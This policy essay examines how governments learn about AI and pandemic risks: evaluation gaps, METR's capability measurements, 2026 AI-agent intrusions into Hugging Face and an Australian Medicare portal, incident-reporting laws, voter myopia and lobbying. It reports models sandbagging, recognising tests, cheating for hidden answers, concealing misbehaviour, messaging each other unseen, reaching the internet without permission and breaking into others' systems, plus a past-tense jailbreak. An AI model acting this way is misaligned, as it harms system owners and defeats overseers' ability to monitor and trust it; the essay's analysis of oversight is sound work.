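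An assessment panel works best for a danger that develops over decades and that scientists study openly. The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce each round of reports, which is far too long for a new virus. It also relies on published work, so it can't uncover information that others withhold. The UN's scientific panel on AI has the same limit, because it has no right to see companies' internal test results.

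## What governments can and cannot learn about AI risk

After the Bletchley Park summit, governments commissioned a regular scientific assessment that, like the UN's panel, is an attempt to give AI something like the IPCC. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads it, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a danger it could have reduced.

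METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has measured how fast their capabilities are advancing. It rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length, called the model's time horizon, has been doubling about every four months among leading models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, if a study takes 16 months from its first test to publication, the newest models will by then have about 16 times the time horizon of the models it tested. Major laws usually take more than 16 months to draft and pass.

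The International AI Safety Report also lags behind AI development. It came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, but this doesn't refute that judgment, because OpenAI could still shut them down. However, a minister who read the report in July would have found nothing in it about the models that broke in.

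### Why tests before release miss so much

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in real use. Some tests measure the wrong thing. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that wouldn't work on a real problem. Other tests miss important changes in a model. In one study they cite, adjusting models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their scores on standard tests.

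Rare failures are difficult to find by testing. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests a week would fail a million times. Tests also cover only the situations that someone thought of. Researchers have got past a model's refusals merely by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

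This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately performed below their ability in experiments. Extra tests cannot fix this if the model recognises them all as tests.

An outsider who sees only a good test result can't tell whether a model is safe or hides its faults well. When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that it reasoned about the test environment. METR (2026) was partly reassured that this behaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

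### One model, three measurements

METR also tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The answer depended on what to do with the runs in which the model had cheated, for example by obtaining a task's hidden answers:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
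| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. The interval is so wide partly because METR excluded runs in which the model cheated, which left no data for several of the long tasks that best separate strong models from weaker ones.

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that finds the hidden answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can write the program. But finding ways around restrictions is also an ability, and it may matter more to a government worried about hacking.

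METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

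The spread in time-horizon estimates can make it unclear when an if-then commitment should take effect. In these commitments, a popular answer to the evidence dilemma, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability, which avoids having to choose between acting now and waiting. If a government had promised to require stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below that limit by one method and above it by the other two.

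### Measurements since June

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models keep improving quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding, but do worse at work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

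*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the newest measurements of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks that a model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, so the researchers could only narrow its time horizon to between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably to 15 to 40 minutes. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

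Statisticians have questioned what AI time horizons mean. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rapid rise in horizons may reflect an easier part of the scale rather than faster progress.

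The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing forecasts based on such tests with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the tests suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October. He points out that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. His argument therefore depends on what companies chose to publish, as METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol did.

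How much a government can learn from AI tests depends on the danger it is concerned about. Tests of hacking ability are fairly informative because a program that tries to break into a computer either works or doesn't. It is harder to test whether AI could soon design better AI without human help, because that depends on judgement as well as coding, and the tests for judgement are new and few. METR also cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity can delay measurements of a new model or make it skip one entirely.

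### What only the developers can see

Developers know what data they used, which problems came up in training and how the model performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can't easily rebuild a model to check a company's claims, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend in costs continues.

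The amount of computation used to train a model is one of the few things outsiders can estimate, but it is becoming a poorer guide to the model's capabilities. Developers can now improve a finished model's answers by letting it use more computation each time it answers. A model below a legal limit on training computation may therefore be more capable than the limit suggests.

The best outside view of an AI developer so far comes from Anthropic, which let METR study internal data and interview staff for about 11 weeks from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.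 Users of the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast. A government that relied on staff surveys would have badly overestimated how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

The models behind these figures were still unreleased. Anyone testing only the products on sale would have been studying older systems, and could not have known how much older they were.

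Most of the evidence behind the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is secret. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing.

METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). One private indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was therefore defensible, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research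 group says*, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR could tell this only because it had access to both versions.

### The incidents of 2026

Four sets of incidents in 2026 show how long it can take for information about an AI system's behaviour to travel. In each, AI agents entered computer systems that belonged to someone else:

| Developer and target | Entry | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Public learned |
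|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 20 October |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (from Hugging Face), 21 July (from OpenAI) |

The Anthropic incidents happened during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's incident also happened during a security test. A Ukrainian article from bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, describes an OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian government website as the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's incidents began a month earlier. The incidents were not disclosed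 in the order they happened, which makes mistakes like this likely.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems three days later. According to a timeline that Willison (2026) reconstructed from a company presentation in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

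People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. An internal team observed agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using a shared service to message each other, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. An outage on 4 July prompted repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand what the agents' messages meant.

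Access to a company's records doesn't help much if the company hasn't understood them. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, one day before that alert, and listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use among the reassuring signs. METR knew only about the incidents OpenAI had shared with it, and OpenAI's leaders didn't yet understand the one that was under way.

OpenAI later asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, for an independent report on the break-in, but limited their review to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Only OpenAI's own account covers the signals of May and June and the company's response after 19 July. OpenAI did include the missed signals and conceded that some could have triggered an earlier response.

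### How the news reached Canberra

The Medicare case went the other way, because the victim noticed nothing. An internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Emails and text messages released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, allow an unusually exact timeline:

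| Australian time | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
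| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the entry to 18 June. Time zones probably explain the difference, since early morning on 19 June in Canberra is still 18 June in California. From Albanese's date, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia.

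For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the incident, which it found only when it searched back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The delay over the next 29 days was deliberate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written.

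Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted against their users' intentions. The company had recently said it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Anthropic testified that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Both companies may have missed incidents, and the Australian government has no independent way to search their records.

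### Who has to report, and to whom

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed turns this into deadlines. The main American laws work in a similar way but cover different events:

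| Law | What developers must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | AI Office, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
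| New York, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | Office within the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers injuries or deaths from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Illinois is also legislating on frontier AI, so a developer may soon have to report the same event to several American government offices.

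All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the event, so they can't shorten the time it takes to notice one. If the EU's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would have been due around 17 August rather than in September. But the limit probably didn't apply, because nobody was hurt, the portal held statistics, and the definitions were written mainly with disasters in mind. Breaches that cause little harm may be the most useful to know about, because they reveal a weakness while it is still easy to fix.

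The EU has less control over models that a company uses only internally, and this affects incident reporting too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI might have had to report the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but it might not have had to if the research model had acted alone.

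Besides receiving reports, the Commission can demand information, as it did in August 2026. But an official has to know what to ask, and before July few outsiders would have thought to ask whether test agents were leaving each other messages.

None of these laws obliged OpenAI to tell Australia anything. American developers must report to European authorities because they sell in Europe, but they have no duty to report to the country where the damage occurs. California's office may pass reports to the federal government, which could then warn an ally, but the law requires neither. The new channel between Washington and Beijing also depends on a government first learning what happened. Australia is now considering a mandatory regime for AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one.

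### Reasons for secrecy, and what answers them

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company made the redactions because explaining exactly what was speeding up its research would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show others how to speed up theirs, worsening the danger METR was worried about. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

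The second reason is serious, because in a race a published shortcut helps every competitor, including the least careful. But it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. Disclosure can also create security risks. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system helps defenders repair their own systems, but it also helps attackers find those that nobody has repaired. A full description of a successful test of whether a model can assist with biological weapons could itself be dangerous.

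Speed can also conflict with accuracy. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described limited access to internal data. Its fuller account on 27 July added findings about customers' content, and on 30 July it corrected its statement about third parties' involvement (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Companies that fear lawsuits or ridicule over early mistakes will prefer to wait, as OpenAI did with Medicare. But the corrections to Hugging Face's notice did little damage, while Services Australia's portal remained open to the same attack for 83 days without the agency knowing. A short first notice clearly marked as provisional, followed by a full report, avoids most of this conflict, and the EU's code of practice works this way.

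Most of the objections are to publishing reports, and they are much weaker against sending confidential reports to a public body. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish pilots for unintentional violations they report this way. California similarly exempts AI developers' incident reports from its public records law. A public body that receives such reports could warn the owners of vulnerable systems without publishing a method of attack, and could compare incidents across companies, which no single developer can do.

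When evidence is confidential, voters can't judge whether a regulator should have acted on it. A company might also report an embarrassing event in confidence mainly to avoid disclosing it publicly. METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers a partial remedy, because METR could publish its conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted material. A public body could do the same, but its access would rest on law rather than on the company's invitation.

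*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by researchers from many countries, argues that policymakers could greatly help research by building systems that require frontier developers to generate and report evidence. Confidential reporting requires, above all, someone competent to read the reports. NASA's reporting system works because analysts with aviation experience read what pilots send. An emergency office or a financial regulator will need people who can tell a harmless software fault from an early sign of something worse, and AI companies pay such people far more than a state government can.

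### What governments did with what they learned

The British government may be the best informed about frontier models, because its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of them before release. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling around every four months. The government's update on AI policy on 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. Three weeks later, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, had carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Parliament's human rights committee has called for legislation, but it did so before that result and because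 of AI's effects on rights more broadly.

The absence of a British AI bill is weak evidence that information makes no difference. Developers don't need a new law to fix the problems AISI finds, and their fixes rarely become public. The government may also have good reasons to wait, including doubts about whether a British law would have much effect on American companies. But it had early and credible warnings, so ignorance can't explain why there is no bill.

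Australia's government responded faster to a much smaller piece of evidence, the Medicare breach. It set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and strengthened its case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. A break-in at a named agency gives one minister a problem that opposition senators can ask about, whereas a general trend in test scores affects everyone a little. This comparison covers only two countries, and Australia was already considering legislation, so the breach may have hastened a decision rather than caused it.

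In the United States, the summer's disclosures led to congressional and regulatory scrutiny and the voluntary White House Accord, but not to a binding federal limit on developers. Supporters and opponents of Amodei's call for a slowdown had seen the same news about escaping agents. They disagreed about the downsides of a slowdown and who would benefit from it, and more incident reports won't resolve that disagreement.

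The binding rules that governments have passed mostly require developers to provide information. Bengio and colleagues list safety evaluations, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reporting among the measures that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce. Such rules are a reasonable response to the evidence dilemma, because they impose little burden if AI turns out to be safe and supply the missing evidence if it doesn't. But they only work if the government receiving the information is organised to use it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for a day and a half in an inbox for public tips, then took another week to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute.

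## Why rare catastrophes get low priority and little money

A government may do very little about a catastrophic risk even when it has good information, staff who understand it and no foreign rival in its way. Prevention costs money now, and its success is hard to see because the catastrophe doesn't happen. Much of the benefit also goes to people who can't vote for the government that paid, because they live abroad or haven't been born yet.

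Suppose a country runs a 1 per cent risk each year of a disaster that would cost it 1,000 (in billions of dollars, say). A measure that costs 2 a year would halve the risk. On average it saves 5 a year, two and a half times its cost. But over a four-year term, a government that does nothing still has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing no disaster (0.99 to the power of 4). If governments adopted the measure in 100 such terms, the results would be roughly these:

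| What happens | Terms out of 100 | What voters see |
|---|---:|---|
| No disaster was coming anyway | 96 | A bill for 8 |
| The measure prevents a disaster | 2 | A bill for 8 |
| A disaster happens despite the measure | 2 | A bill for 8, and a disaster |

Voters can't tell the first row from the second, so even a government that saved the country 1,000 gets no credit. In the third row, the government seems to have wasted the money.

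This problem is worse when much of the benefit goes to other countries or comes after a government's term. If 70 per cent of the loss would fall on other countries, the measure saves the country that pays for it only 1.5 a year, which is less than it costs, so the government has a reason to free ride. Suppose instead that the whole loss falls at home, but the measure is a single investment of 60 that halves the risk for 50 years. It saves 250 over its lifetime but only 20 in the first four years, so a government that counted only the savings within a four-year term would turn it down.

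### What American voters reward

Voters could correct this by rewarding politicians who prepare. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether Americans do. Healy and Malhotra combined results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of damage from storms, floods and other disasters, and of federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and firefighter training. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so a county's long-standing party loyalty couldn't account for the result.

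Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party there, or one extra vote for around every $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

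Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevents. When a county received 1 per cent more preparedness money over two election cycles, its damage in the next cycle was about 0.1 per cent lower. Nationally, that means $6.7 million of spending prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for every dollar. Flood defences last longer than four years, so they added later savings, adjusted for interest and wear, and estimated a total saving of about $15 for every dollar.

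That figure is an average over past projects. Healy and Malhotra point out that the next dollar would save less if officials chose the most urgent projects first. Their margin of error implies that a dollar could save anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 within one cycle. Even the low end is more than the dollar spent, and the calculation leaves out deaths and injuries.

Disaster relief won votes for the president's party only when it went directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole town, won no votes, so voters may be rewarding cheques rather than relief in general. The study can't show whether they would also reward cheques for preparedness, because individuals received only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending. Presidents also sent more relief to counties that already supported them, so some of the link between relief and votes may run the other way, although the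 researchers controlled for the previous election result.

Voters' short memories don't seem to explain the pattern. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term. However, when a levee is finished in time for an election, voters usually haven't yet seen it hold back a flood.

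### Whether voters really oppose prevention

Experience of disaster doesn't seem to make people favor spending more on preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. People who had lived through a disaster, or whose county had suffered one, didn't consistently put more money into preparedness, although patient people did.

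Support for prevention depended on what people learned about its cost and effectiveness, and the effects were similar for supporters of both parties. In one of the experiments, respondents considered a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, on a river that flooded once every ten years. The researchers randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Even the most expensive dam would pay for itself in seven years on average. Bechtel and Mannino suggest that voters may favour relief because they underestimate how well prevention works and overestimate its price.

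Politicians may also misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators typically expect the public to prefer disaster relief to preparedness, although the public cares about both equally.

These findings are compatible with the election results. People can tell a researcher that they support preparedness and still not notice, four years later, who paid for a levee. If so, politicians could gain votes by making prevention visible. In the late 1990s the US government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to plan for disasters with local businesses and residents. Healy and Malhotra report that the president's party did 1.9 per cent better there between 1996 and 2000 than in other counties. They call this only suggestive, because the government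 chose the communities and they may have differed in other ways.

### Alarm and neglect

A large disaster makes prevention popular for a while. In January 2005 California's water department warned that the state's levees were a "ticking time bomb", but little happened until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans itself, 30 per cent of residents named levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding in late 2006. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent called flood protection the top concern, though the two questions differed, which exaggerates the fall. An earlier cycle of this kind had contributed to the disaster. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965 the government started to improve the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978, but it postponed the date to 1991 and then to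 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived.

Pandemic funding has followed a similar course. COVID-19 caused more than 20 million excess deaths and cost the world economy over $10 trillion, according to a speech by the head of the WHO (2026). Government health spending increased sharply in the first two years of the pandemic but fell in 2022 as energy and food prices rose, Health Policy Watch reported. That year donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare. In its first three rounds, countries asked for more than six times the money available, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). Applicants have a reason to ask for more than they need, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

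In 2018, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) to check whether the world was preparing for the next outbreak. GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that investment hasn't kept up with the risk. Development assistance for health has fallen to levels last seen in 2009. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* reports the board's explanation that governments invest just after a crisis and often cut back when the public stops thinking about it. The board's mandate ends in 2026, and it has asked for a permanent successor.

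Fading memory is only one reason rare catastrophes get low priority and little money. The Independent Panel (2025) noted that the United States, long the largest funder of global health security, had largely withdrawn from cooperation on it. Its dispute with the WHO was not only about money.

Attention has fallen among specialists too. In the UN's 2026 survey, new pandemics and biological risks fell more in perceived importance than any other risk. Two years earlier they had been among the ten most important risks in three regions of the world, and now they are in no region's top ten, allAfrica reports. Respondents also thought biological risks were less imminent, which moved them down eight places in the ranking by imminence, according to Xinhua.

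The ranking shows only relative concern, though, and respondents had good reason to worry more about war. They also answered before the travel bans over Ebola in May. The loss of attention matters because funding tends to fall with it, as the UN report warns.

In the same survey, 86 per cent of respondents said that funding for risk reduction and prevention was inadequate, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Many of them work for organisations that would receive more if funding rose, and respondents can call a budget inadequate without saying what they would cut to increase it. A lack of money may also result from governments' priorities rather than cause their failure to act, which would fit its ranking seventh among the barriers in 2024.

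### When a few firms pay and everyone benefits

Measures against rare catastrophes can be neglected even when nobody opposes them, and some also face determined opposition. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and bring $10 in benefits to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. Each company could sensibly spend millions to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it for $10. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake organise easily, while large groups whose members each have little at stake usually don't.

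Fossil fuel companies' resistance to climate policy is well documented. Exxon's scientists began modelling global warming in the late 1970s. In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared those projections with later temperatures and found that between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80 per cent of the company's internal documents on the subject acknowledged human-caused warming, but only 12 per cent of its paid newspaper editorials did, and most of the editorials expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

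Oil, coal and car companies also worked through the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. The coalition's own scientific advisers had written in 1995 that the basis for the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", as the *New York Times* revealed in 2009. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, partly because of the coalition's input, according to a State Department official's notes for a meeting with the group that June.

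Those notes aren't proof, because officials flatter their visitors. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, so the companies were probably reinforcing existing opposition. But they kept up the pressure for a long time. The sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on climate lobbying in Washington between 2000 and 2016, and found that the fossil fuel, transport and utility industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

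### AI companies' lobbying

Anthropic first registered to lobby the US government in 2023. It spent at least $50,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of that year, while Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The same article reports that more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as two years earlier. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

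Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on lobbying between July and September 2026, at $2.11 million and $1.53 million. The chip maker Nvidia spent $2.15 million. A watchdog put the three companies' total higher, at $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in how companies may count their spending. Older technology companies still spend as much or more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

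These sums don't show what a company wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a company may list a bill in a filing without stating whether it supports the bill. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, for example, but Anthropic has publicly supported tight limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia has opposed them. OpenAI lobbied on oversight of AI safety and on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies would probably need such protection to coordinate a slowdown, but it could also protect ordinary collusion.

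Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By November 2025 it had raised over $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Brockman donated personally, not on OpenAI's behalf. The total is about 17 times what Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together reported for lobbying in their record quarter.

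The committee generally opposes AI regulation. It started a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An affiliated group announced $10 million in advertising for a single federal law that would override state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Meta set up two super PACs of its own and promised "tens of millions" for one of them.

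Some companies have also pushed for rules. Anthropic endorsed California's law on frontier AI in September 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. OpenAI told Australia's parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting. This doesn't follow from Olson's argument, but the race model can explain it, since a rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of being careless. A company may also support a rule it already follows because complying costs its rivals more. A company that calls for national regulation may also be asking for weaker rules, if the national law would replace stricter state laws.

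Opponents of regulation in the AI industry haven't always won. They failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. New York passed an amended version of the RAISE Act. But Congress hasn't passed binding safety rules for frontier developers. It might not have passed them even without lobbying, because it rarely passes major technology laws.

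### When low priority is reasonable

Ministers may have better reasons for neglecting rare catastrophes than winning the next election. A health minister in a poor country knows that measles and malaria will kill children this year, and roughly how many lives vaccines and bed nets would save. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophic pandemic are partly guesswork, and estimates of the probability of losing control over AI are almost entirely guesswork. People could die if the minister moved money from vaccines and bed nets to preventing these catastrophes.

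The usual reply is that a decision doesn't require an exact probability. In the first example, the measure cost 2 a year and halved the risk of a loss of 1,000, so it pays for itself if the yearly risk is above 0.4 per cent. An official who thinks the risk is between 0.5 and 3 per cent can approve it without knowing more. If the official considers 0.1 and 1.9 per cent equally likely, the average is 1 per cent, and the measure reduces the expected loss by 5 a year, which is more than it costs.

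If a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 costs $10 trillion and happens once a century, the average loss is $100 billion a year, not counting deaths. A programme that reduced the loss by a tenth would be worth $10 billion a year. If such pandemics happened only once in 300 years, the programme would still be worth over $3 billion a year.

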